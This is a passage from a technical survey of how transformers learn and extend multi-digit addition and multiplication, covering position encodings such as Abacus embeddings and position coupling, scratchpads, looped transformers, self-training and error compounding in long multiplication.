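Two methods from May 2024 put the place value into the position encoding itself. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduced Abacus embeddings, which start counting again at the beginning of every number. Since all the numbers are in reversed format, digits of equal place value get the same position number. For 478 + 56 = 534, the tokens and their positions are:

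| Token | 8 | 7 | 4 | + | 6 | 5 | = | 4 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After writing the units digit 4, which has position 1, the model finds the digits with position 2, which are 7 and 5. With the carry they make 13, so it writes 3. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

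If the model had only seen numbers of up to 20 digits, position 50 would still have an untrained vector. McLeish and colleagues therefore numbered the digits from a random starting point between 1 and 100 during training, using the same starting point for every number in a problem. The digits of a three-digit number might get positions 71, 72 and 73. Training on 20-digit numbers then covers positions up to about 120. Vectors for later positions remain untrained, so the method only raises the limit.

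Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed almost the same idea independently. They reversed only the answer, and added zeros to make the operands equally long and leave room for a final carry. The sum becomes 478+056=4350, and with a starting number of 2 the positions are:

| Token | 4 | 7 | 8 | + | 0 | 5 | 6 | = | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
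| Coupled position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Here all the units digits have position 4, the tens 3 and the hundreds 2. The positions count down through the answer because its digits are written in reverse. The starting number is again random in training.

Both methods extended addition much further than earlier ones. McLeish and colleagues trained models for a day on one GPU, using 20 million sums of up to 20 digits. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, including operands of unequal length, their models with ordinary layers averaged 92.9% accuracy over three runs. Repeating layers and feeding the input into every layer again raised this to 99.1%.

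Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models on sums in several length ranges and ran each experiment eight times. The table lists the longest sums their models could do alongside the results of Zhou and colleagues. Cho and colleagues required a median accuracy above 95%, while Zhou and colleagues counted their best run.

| Longest numbers in training | Index hints and FIRE, best run | Position coupling, median run |
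|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The test stopped at 200 digits, so the last two models might have handled longer sums. Training on up to 160 digits gave good results at 500. These scores are somewhat inflated because Cho and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, though the models never trained on such sums.

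### Whether the design does the model's work

In these designs, the position numbers line up the digits for the model, whereas a child learning column addition has to learn to do this. A test of length generalisation might be meant to check whether the model can discover that alignment itself. Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to build the known structure of a task into a transformer, and they limit it to tasks whose structure is explicit.

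These results cannot show that transformers work out place value for themselves, so the objection is sound on that question. But the experiments also address why models fail on longer numbers. McLeish and colleagues suspected that aligning the digits was a bigger obstacle than adding them. The position numbers mark which digits belong together, but they don't supply the fact that 7 + 5 makes 12 or the rule for when to carry. The models learned how to add and carry from short sums, then did so correctly on numbers several times as long. What they had learned was therefore general enough for longer numbers, and alignment had been the main obstacle.

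A control experiment by Cho and colleagues strengthens this reply. Models trained with random starting numbers and ordinary absolute positions still failed on longer sums, so the random starts did not produce the improvement by themselves, even though they train all the position vectors. Models without position encoding also failed. Index hints, which supply the same alignment through extra marker tokens, worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70. With hints, the model has to connect each marker to the digit beside it and also write the markers in its answer.

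There is some evidence that the coupled models learn to use the alignment for column addition. Cho and colleagues examined a model with one layer and two attention heads, trained on sums of up to five digits. One head attended to the two operand digits in the current column. The other attended to the digits in the previous column, including the answer digit already written there, which together are enough to work out the carry.

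Abacus embeddings may be hard to use in a general language model. They need numbers written with the lowest digit first, whereas ordinary text puts the highest digit first. Without the reversal, counting from the left in 478 + 56 would give the hundreds digit 4 and the tens digit 5 the same position. McLeish and colleagues found that Abacus embeddings improve addition when combined with rotary encoding or FIRE, so they could in principle fit into a general model. But they did not test the embeddings on ordinary language, and a general model would also have to process dates, telephone numbers and decimals, where digits at the same position may not have the same place value.

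### A failure in stages

A model can get more than alignment wrong on longer numbers. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a very small, one-layer GPT with learned absolute position encodings on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The training data therefore contained every combination of two digits and a carry. The model got 92% of these sums right but almost no three-digit ones.

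The first difficulty was layout. When Shintani wrote the same small sums with extra zeros, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Including the new layout in the training data raised it to 44%.

Shintani also tried simplified versions of position coupling and of an Abacus-like encoding, and neither got more than 0.02% right in the new layout. This seems to contradict the results at 100 and 200 digits, but Shintani's models trained on a single length, whereas McLeish and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used every length up to a maximum. The Abacus-like model also got only 43% of its own training problems right, so it had not learned addition well enough for a fair test of whether that learning extends. The results do show that a suitable position encoding is not enough by itself.

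Once the model could handle the layout, it still got the hundreds digit wrong. In sums of two-digit numbers, the answer's hundreds digit is 1 if there is a carry from the tens and 0 otherwise. The model had learned to use this digit only to mark a carry, a rule that fits all the training data but fails on 241 + 320. Extra examples aimed at this error made the model favor the correct digit, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the first two digits right rose from almost zero to 69%.

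Only about 5% of those answers were fully correct, because the model now failed to combine the correct upper digits with the correct lower ones. Shintani compared several equal-sized sets of extra examples. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits worked best, giving 54% to 70% accuracy on three kinds of three-digit sum, compared with 31% to 42% for an equal amount of control data.

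When a larger, two-layer model got the upper digits of an answer right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens. It tended to write a digit that was too small when the tens produced no carry and too large when they did. Further examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit answer, from 66% to 82% over ten seeds.

Every repair after the first used examples chosen to correct particular mistakes, so the final scores show what the two-digit sums had left undetermined, not how well the model generalises from them. Training on many lengths closes some of these gaps. Training data with numbers of up to 20 digits contain thousands of ordinary hundreds digits, so the model cannot learn to treat that place as a carry sign. This may be one reason Abacus embeddings and position coupling worked so well in their original experiments, and Cho and colleagues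 could reach longer sums by raising the longest training length from 10 digits to 30.

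## Written steps, repeated layers and self-training

A transformer with 12 layers does 12 rounds of computation before it writes each token, whether the sum has three digits or thirty. Column addition takes one step per column, so if the layers handled the columns one at a time, a long enough run of carries would need more layers than the model has. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this limit partly explains why large models fail at long sums.

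A model with a fixed number of layers could in principle add long numbers by using a shortcut. Whether a column receives a carry depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not total 9, and attention could find that column directly. But a model would have to learn this shortcut from examples, and random sums rarely contain the long runs of columns totaling 9 that would demonstrate it. Researchers have instead tried to make the amount of computation grow with the length of the numbers, by having the model write out intermediate steps or run the same layers more times.

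### A scratchpad for one sum

Nye and colleagues trained models to write their working in a scratchpad before the answer. In their format, the working for 478 + 356 looks like this, with "C" for the carry:

| Line the model writes | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 7 8 + 3 5 6 , C: 0 | Copy the problem, with no carry yet |
| 4 7 + 3 5 , 4 C: 1 | 8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1 |
| 4 + 3 , 3 4 C: 1 | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
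| , 8 3 4 C: 0 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 0 8 3 4 | Put the last carry in front |
| 8 3 4 | Give the final answer |

Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one. The model adds the last digit of each number and the carry, and copies the rest, so no token requires more than one column of arithmetic. Writing the result also turns a slightly inaccurate internal value into a definite digit, which keeps small errors from building up.

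The disadvantage is length. Not counting carries, the first four lines contain 18 digits, and the same format needs 165 digits for a ten-digit sum and more than 15,000 for a 100-digit one. Nye and colleagues kept to problems whose working fitted into 512 tokens.

They fine-tuned pretrained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads could solve new sums of these lengths, while models trained to answer directly could not, even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, the models without scratchpads failed completely. Those with scratchpads improved steadily with size, but Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* that even the largest did not do well.

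The failure of the direct models is weak evidence that written steps are necessary, because Nogueira and colleagues' T5 learned to answer 15-digit sums directly when it was given place markers. But the scratchpad did help for the reason Nye and colleagues proposed. Worked examples contain more information than bare answers, so Nye's team tested whether training on them was enough. When the team took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly, it found no significant benefit from the earlier training, so the models had to write the steps while answering for the scratchpad to help.

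### Scratchpads in training and in the prompt

Nye and colleagues tested only two lengths beyond the training data. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) went further in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* and found that models trained on scratchpads often do not generalize to longer problems. Their two tasks were simpler than addition. In parity, the model determines whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. In variable assignment, it follows a short program that sets and changes true-or-false values, and gives the final value. Both tasks resemble carrying because the model has to keep updating a small piece of information.

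Researchers fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40 digits. Without scratchpads, models of every size did well at the trained lengths but badly on longer strings.

Unfamiliar positions cannot fully explain this. In another experiment, every string had 30 digits and only the number of ones varied. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% within that range and no better than chance outside it. It had apparently learned to count the ones all at once and match each count to an answer, instead of updating the answer one digit at a time.

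Models fine-tuned on scratchpads failed in similar ways. On longer strings, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. Anil and colleagues added blank tokens so that the digit needed for each step was always at a distance the models had seen in training. This helped, but large errors remained. They concluded that the extra digits in a longer string make it harder for the model to pick out the right one.

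A scratchpad shown in the prompt worked better. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and gave the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few solved examples that recorded the state of the coin after each person. From examples with only a few people, the model learned to solve many problems with up to 20. Anil and colleagues rated the different combinations as follows:

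| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer problems | Better with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and solved examples | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning on scratchpads | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Scratchpads in the prompt | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with scratchpads in the prompt | Near-perfect | Near-perfect on some tasks | Yes |

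Fine-tuning the model on coin problems without examples in the prompt improved its overall performance but made it worse on the longest problems. This suggests that fine-tuning ties the procedure to the lengths seen in training, while a pretrained model can continue a pattern from its prompt beyond the length of the examples.

However, the coin story may have made the task easier. Each person had a number and a different name, which appeared in both the question and the solution. The model could match these to find its place, as it can with index hints. In variable assignment, putting scratchpads in the prompt made little difference to how well a fine-tuned model handled longer programs.

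### Coarse and fine steps

The amount of detail in the steps also matters. Qian and colleagues tested this on addition, using numbers of one to five digits for training and up to 30 digits for testing. They gave GPT-3 four solved examples and fine-tuned T5 and another small model on 1,000 examples. They compared fine steps, which showed how to work out each carry and join each new digit to the answer so far, with coarse steps, which omitted both.

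Both kinds of steps helped GPT-3, but fine steps helped more, at familiar lengths and longer ones. Marker letters beside the digits raised accuracy further, but accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. T5 gained less from fine steps on long numbers, possibly because fine-tuning had fitted it too closely to the short ones.

Much of the remaining difficulty was in copying. GPT-3 could copy random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but became unreliable beyond about 30 digits when the digits were all the same. T5, fine-tuned to copy numbers of up to five digits, got only 78% right on five-digit numbers such as 22222. Qian and colleagues suspect that these models find the next digit to copy by matching the last few digits they wrote against the original. This would not work in a row of identical digits, where every place looks the same. A scratchpad consists mostly of copying, so a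 single skipped digit can make the answer wrong even when all the arithmetic is right.

A model can also learn the wrong rule from vague steps. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), a different group from the two Zhou groups above, discuss the sum 182 + 376 in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*. Only the second column from the right, 8 + 7, produces a carry. The example fits the real rule for carrying, but it also fits wrong ones, such as carrying when exactly one of the two digits is odd, or carrying only from the second column.

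Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that left as little as possible to interpretation, a method they call algorithmic prompting. Each step showed the digits, the equation that added them and the reason for the carry. They also copied the remaining digits onto each new line, so that the model always used the last digit instead of having to find one by its position. Removing either the explicit carry calculation or this copying reduced accuracy.

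They gave Codex three worked additions with answers of up to five digits. It got 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right, compared with 9.5% when the examples had no working. Longer sums would not have fitted into the model's input. In subtraction, accuracy at 14 digits rose from 16.7% to 65.6%. The format of Nye and colleagues had worked in fine-tuning but did extremely badly as a prompt, probably because a handful of examples can fit wrong rules that 100,000 training examples exclude.

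Most of the errors under algorithmic prompting came early in a calculation, when the model still had many digits to process. This fits the finding of Anil and colleagues that extra digits are a distraction. Breaking a procedure into small steps makes it less ambiguous and leaves less to do in each step, but the model can still lose its place in a long number.

*Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues, 2022) adds marker tokens to written explanations to help models handle numbers longer than those in their examples. Given five such examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3 got about 60% of 14-digit sums right. A small T5 fine-tuned without explanations on 100,000 sums of up to five digits failed on numbers with more than six digits.

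In all these prompting experiments, "longer" means longer than the examples in the prompt, not necessarily longer than the sums in the training data. The experiments do show that the same model can do much better on long sums when given a detailed procedure.

However, a detailed procedure can interfere with other work. Zhou and colleagues tested Codex on word problems with large numbers and let it pass each addition to a second copy that had the addition prompt. The share of additions done correctly rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, and the share of problems solved doubled to 55.8%. But the first copy set up only 57.7% of the problems correctly, down from 70.6%, apparently because the special notation for passing on an addition interfered with its reasoning.

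### Running the same layers more often

A model can also do more computation on longer sums without writing any steps. A looped transformer, sometimes called a universal transformer, sends its own output back through the same layers. Jelassi and colleagues and McLeish and colleagues trained such models with a fixed number of passes. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, made the number of passes depend on the length of the problem.

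They used binary addition, in which every digit is 0 or 1 and two ones in a column make 0 with a carry of 1. A simple loop can add such numbers. In each pass, it adds every column while ignoring carries, and moves the carries one place to the left to form a second number. The next pass adds these two numbers. For 11 + 01, which is 3 + 1, it works like this:

| Pass | Column totals without carries | Carries, moved one place left |
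|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The result is 100 in binary, or 4. Numbers with $n$ digits need at most $n + 1$ passes, and every pass does the same thing. Fan and colleagues proved that a program built from operations suited to a transformer can run such a loop.

This program only shows that a solution exists. The models had to learn their own solutions from problems and answers, without intermediate results, but the training data included the number of passes, which equalled the number of digits. The same layers had to produce a correct eight-digit sum after eight passes and a correct nine-digit sum after nine, so training favoured a step that the model could repeat.

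The looped model was trained to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, written in the usual order. It was still almost perfect on numbers ten digits longer than any in training. An ordinary transformer failed at that length, even with 20 times as many layers as the looped model's repeated block. A model that always looped 20 times did better than the ordinary transformer but worse than the looped model that made more passes for longer numbers.

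In these tests, Fan and colleagues set the number of passes the model made. They also tried running it for longer and using the answer from its most confident pass, which worked nearly as well on addition. The exact stopping point mattered little because the model tended to keep the right answer once it reached it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines how such a model can handle longer problems than it was trained on, using a task in which the model follows links between facts. One looped model trained on up to 12 links learned a step that it reused at later positions.

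Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) extended a loop to much deeper problems in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, but built far more of the method into the model. Their problems are fully bracketed additions and multiplications that keep only the last digit of each result. The model counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, works them all out at once and replaces each with its value. Given ((2 + 3) × 4), it gets (5 × 4) after one pass and 0, the last digit of 20, after two. It stops when no brackets remain.

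Ito and colleagues trained this model on expressions with one or two levels of brackets. It had 924 parameters and learned the task from all ten random starting points. It then solved every test problem with 3 to 30 levels, 100 at each depth. Looped transformers without the special design fell to 10–23% accuracy at three levels, where guessing would give 10%, even though Ito and colleagues specified the number of passes.

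The comparison shows that a loop alone does not make a model use a repeatable step. The special design supplied much of that step by directing the model to the deepest brackets and keeping each bracketed expression separate from the others. Because only the last digit counts, the model also never has to carry, which is the main difficulty of long addition. Ito and colleagues say that their method does not directly support long addition with carries.

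### Training on the model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer's training but not its design. Three of them had worked on the NanoGPT experiments. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often handle numbers slightly longer than those it trained on. The model answers problems one digit longer, trains on its own answers together with the earlier data, then moves on to the next length.

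In one self-training experiment, researchers trained a 14-million-parameter model without position encoding on 2 million correct additions of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, all in reversed format. In each round that followed, the model answered 50,000 new problems, one digit longer than before, and trained on its own answers. It reached almost perfect accuracy at 100 digits, although the researchers had supplied correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits.

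With the digits in the usual order, the same method collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers at one length led the model to produce even more wrong answers at the next, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. The model also learned its own mistakes, and when they retested it on 19-digit problems it had got wrong, its accuracy fell further with each round.

Lee and colleagues solved this by discarding answers that were probably wrong, without looking up the right ones. Wrong answers to longer problems were often too short because the model had left out digits, so they compared each answer with the longest in its batch and removed those that were much shorter. The model started with sums of up to 10 digits and, over 60 rounds, kept its accuracy above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

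A length filter cannot catch a wrong answer that has the right number of digits. For harder tasks, the researchers trained several models from different random seeds and kept only the answers on which most of them agreed. In one multiplication experiment with written steps, the five models averaged 31% accuracy on problems of a new size, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four of them agreed on were correct. Voting works because models trained from different seeds tend to make different mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake that they all share.

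Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers to the training data and found that the model tolerated them up to a limit, which was higher after 20 rounds of self-training than after five. Completely random answers did less harm than answers with a few digits dropped or slightly altered. Answers of the second kind resemble the model's real mistakes, so they may be easier to learn as a pattern.

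The model generalises from 16 digits to 100 in many small steps, one in each round, so by the time it reaches 100 digits it has already trained on sums of nearly that length. The longer the model had trained in this way, the further beyond its latest training length it could add with over 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore introduced several new lengths per round, which let the model reach long sums sooner. But they chose those lengths by checking the model's accuracy against correct answers, which would not be possible on a task with unknown answers.

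### Following a procedure or finding one

Algorithmic prompting gives a model a complete procedure, so success shows only that the model can follow it. Zhou and colleagues' tests confirm this. Accuracy dropped slightly when they put errors into a minority of the worked steps, but fell to almost zero when they put the same kind of error into every step. Codex was therefore using the rule in the prompt rather than relying on what it already knew about addition.

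Results are weaker evidence of a model's arithmetic ability when a program does more of the work. Qian and colleagues kept GPT-3 and T5 at 100% accuracy on sums of up to 30 digits with a method they call a tutor. The model only wrote commands, such as moving a cursor one place to the left or adding the digits under it, and a program did the adding and kept track of the carry. The model learned from 15 examples to repeat two commands until it reached the end of the number.

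Mohsenvand (2026) divided the work differently in *Sketchpad*, where a program lays out the problem on a grid and shows a small pretrained model three cells at a time. The model supplies the digit and the carry. Addition requires only 242 different views, including those with blank cells, and Mohsenvand checked that the model was right on all of them. A formal proof shows that the model is then right on sums of any length, provided the program works as intended. No finite set of tests could give this guarantee if the model could also read its earlier steps, as it does with a scratchpad.

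The system solved all 220 problems in a test with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten general models working without such a program, solved 217. But the small model had learned a table of single-column results, and the program supplied the method for applying them to numbers of any length.

Experiments that supply the procedure are still useful despite this objection. People learn column addition from a teacher, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. Following a procedure is also harder for a language model than it may seem. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on parity problems with every step written out, yet the models made mistakes in the first few steps of longer problems. When a model fails despite being given the complete procedure, the lack of a method cannot be the reason.

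Evidence that models can find a method themselves has to come from training on answers alone. Fan and colleagues gave their looped models no worked steps, but they did supply the number of passes, which indicated how much sequential work each problem needed. Lee and colleagues gave their addition models neither, but they chose the order of the training lengths, and in the 100-digit experiment they also wrote the digits in an order that makes carrying easier. The model that reached 70 digits in the usual order had less help, so it is better evidence that a transformer can find a rule for addition that keeps working as numbers grow, although its accuracy does not show what that rule is.

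## Why multiplication is harder to learn and to extend

Long multiplication ends in an addition, so it has all the difficulties of long sums and some of its own. The product 37 × 925 = 34,225 takes six multiplications of single digits, because each of the two digits in 37 has to meet each of the three in 925. Pupils usually work in rows. They calculate 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 74 and 37 × 9 = 333, shift the second and third results to the left, and add 185 + 740 + 33,300. Sorting the six digit products by column gives the same answer:

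| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 5 | 0 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Tens | 7 × 2 + 3 × 5 | 3 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 7 × 9 + 3 × 2 | 3 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 3 × 9 | 7 | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Adding two $n$-digit numbers takes $n$ column sums, but multiplying them takes $n^2$ digit products, with the most in the middle columns. For two four-digit numbers, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products. The carry can reach 35, compared with at most 1 when adding two numbers.

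Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) write this as a formula in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, and $r_k$ is the carry out of column $k$, then

$$\hat c_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor.$$

Here $\hat c_k$ is the column total, such as the 72 in the hundreds, and $c_k$ is the digit to write. Because of the carries, $c_k$ depends on every digit product with $i + j \le k$. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 digit products.

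### Easy digits at the ends, hard ones in the middle

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two operands, and the operands' first digits are usually enough to make a good guess at the product's first digit. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, calculated how much knowing certain input digits reduces the uncertainty about each digit of the product. For two five-digit numbers, the two last digits remove all the uncertainty about the product's last digit, and the two first digits remove 79% of it for the product's first digit. One place in from either end, the same pairs remove only 9–10%. For the middle digits, no single input digit or pair removes even 1%.

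Fine-tuned models show the same pattern. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for digits at both ends of the answer, even with the smallest training set, but fell to about 10% for digits in the middle, which is no better than guessing.

Accuracy on the lowest digits can also carry over to longer numbers. When Jelassi and colleagues asked only for the last two digits of a product, a model trained on numbers of up to five digits was still always right on 35-digit numbers. When asked for the last three digits, the same kind of model scored 55.1% on 30-digit numbers and 3.9% on 35-digit numbers.

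General-purpose models often get even the last digit of a product wrong. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that models answering without written steps often gave the correct first digit with confidence but missed the last, which requires only multiplying the two units digits. Supplying all the correct higher digits of a product of two five-digit numbers raised Llama 2-13B's average probability for the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43, and Mistral-7B's from 0.22 to 0.55. These higher digits would not help a model that simply multiplied the units digits. Wrong digits in the middle of a model's answer may lead to errors in the digits that follow.

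Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, examined the wrong digits in models' answers. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit to three by four, and asked for only the answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0%. Gemma-4-E2B got 11.6% right on two-digit by four-digit problems but only 2.6% on three-digit by three-digit ones. Both kinds have five- or six-digit answers, so answer length can't explain the gap. The three-by-three problems require multiplying nine pairs of digits instead of eight, and up to three of the results fall in one column instead of two.

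When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, against 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by exactly one, as would happen with a faulty carry. However, errors did not cluster where a carry was nearly due, a pattern other researchers had found in addition problems. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it may be specific to the Qwen family.

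### Larger products and more training

In early 2023, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%, according to Dziri and colleagues. Deng, Choi and Shieber tested longer numbers in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), with five solved examples in the prompt. ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written steps.) The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

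| Digits in each number | GPT-3.5, answer only | GPT-3.5, with steps | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 43 | 4 | 77 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 44 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether these models had just seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of the approximately 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It became almost perfect on the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Another version, trained to write out long multiplication step by step on problems of up to three digits by two, was also almost perfect at those sizes but failed entirely on larger ones.

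Longer training did not improve accuracy on larger products. Neural networks occasionally start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon called grokking. To test for this, Dziri and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the problems with direct answers, which cost $50,000, and 40 passes through those with written steps, which cost another $40,000. Training on every product of up to five digits by five would have cost an estimated $12 million, or $700 million with written steps.

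They also trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million products of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit, to test whether GPT-3's tokeniser had caused the errors. It still failed on three-digit products, a size it had trained on. The failure is probably due more to the format than to transformers themselves, because Shen and colleagues got a much smaller GPT-2 to multiply five-digit numbers perfectly by padding the numbers and reversing the answer.

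### Matching familiar calculations

Dziri and colleagues thought that the models pieced together stretches of calculation they had seen before instead of learning to multiply. To test this, they drew each calculation as a graph. In the graph for 7 × 49, the input digits are the starting points, every intermediate result is a node, and arrows lead to each node from the values that produced it. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain of steps from an input digit to the answer.

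They checked whether the whole calculation leading to each node in a model's written working appeared in the training data. It did so significantly more often when the model got the problem right. The model's mistakes also fit their view, because errors in a single step were less common than correct steps applied to a wrong earlier result. So the model could carry out most steps but not a long series of them.

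This evidence is only a correlation, and it has the same weakness as the link between accuracy and the frequency of numbers in GPT-J's training text. Calculations with zeros and small digits recur in many problems, but they are also easier, so a model that had learned a slightly unreliable rule would do better on those problems too.

The written steps often did not determine the answer. On products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, which the fine-tuning had not covered, 82.3% of the correct answers followed steps with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorized some of these products during its original training. It may also have estimated the answer directly, without using the steps it wrote. In either case, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model followed its written procedure.

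### Whether errors must compound

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that models must fail on large enough problems. If a model makes a mistake in each of $n$ separate steps with probability $\epsilon$, and the mistakes are independent, it gets every step right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Suppose a mistake still leads to the right answer by luck with probability at most $c$. Then

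$$P(\text{right answer}) \le (1-\epsilon)^n + c\,\bigl[1-(1-\epsilon)^n\bigr],$$

which falls exponentially towards $c$. Dziri and colleagues apply this to multiplication by treating each row, such as 37 × 5, as one step.

A second version covers steps that depend on one another. Let $s_n$ be the probability that the result is right after $n$ steps. The result is right if the previous one was right and the model made no mistake, or if the previous one was wrong and the model recovered by luck, so $s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$. As $n$ grows, this bound approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With a 1% chance of error ($\epsilon$) and a 0.1% chance of recovery ($c$), accuracy ends up at no more than about 9%.

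The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't determine how large $\epsilon$ is. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* describes small transformers that add 30 numbers of 30 digits each by writing out running totals. This takes 1,023 tokens, all of which must be right, and the median accuracy was at least 90%. If errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 tokens. At that rate, accuracy would still decline on long enough problems, but too slowly to be a fundamental obstacle to multiplying five-digit numbers.

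Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also applies beyond transformers, to any imperfect way of carrying out the steps, including a person with a pencil. People deal with this by checking their work, and a model that finds and corrects its mistakes is much more likely to recover than it would be by luck.

More seriously, the formula does not predict the failures Dziri and colleagues observed. If a model gets 99% of two-row products right, the same error rate per row would give 98.5% on three-row products. The fine-tuned GPT-3 instead went from near-perfect accuracy to complete failure on larger problems. Its error rate per row must have risen steeply at the unfamiliar size, but the theorem treats that rate as fixed.

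### Training a model to drop its written steps

Deng and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to multiply fairly large numbers without writing any steps, if it writes them early in training. Their method, implicit chain of thought, trains the model on worked examples and gradually removes the working. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of every number reversed. Later stages remove the first token of the working, then the second, and so on until the model goes straight from the problem to the answer.

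They applied this to GPT-2 Small, with 808,000 training problems for each size. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

The written steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens, so leaving them out made the model 11 times faster. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced an earlier version of this method, in which one model learns from the internal states of another that writes out its steps. This version raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit products from 2% to 96%, but GPT-2 Small reached only 10%.

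This seems to contradict Nye and colleagues, who found that training with a scratchpad did not help a model that later had to answer directly. The difference may be how quickly the steps were removed. Nye's team removed them all at once, whereas Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data and got worse results on seven-digit multiplication when they removed 16. At 11 digits, GPT-2 Small still needed some of its steps, but its accuracy stayed above 70% with enough of them removed to make it four times faster.

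GPT-2 Small learned to combine 81 products of single digits in its 12 layers, so a lack of capacity does not explain its failure under ordinary training. But Deng and colleagues trained it separately for each problem size, so the result does not show whether it can multiply numbers longer than those in training.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

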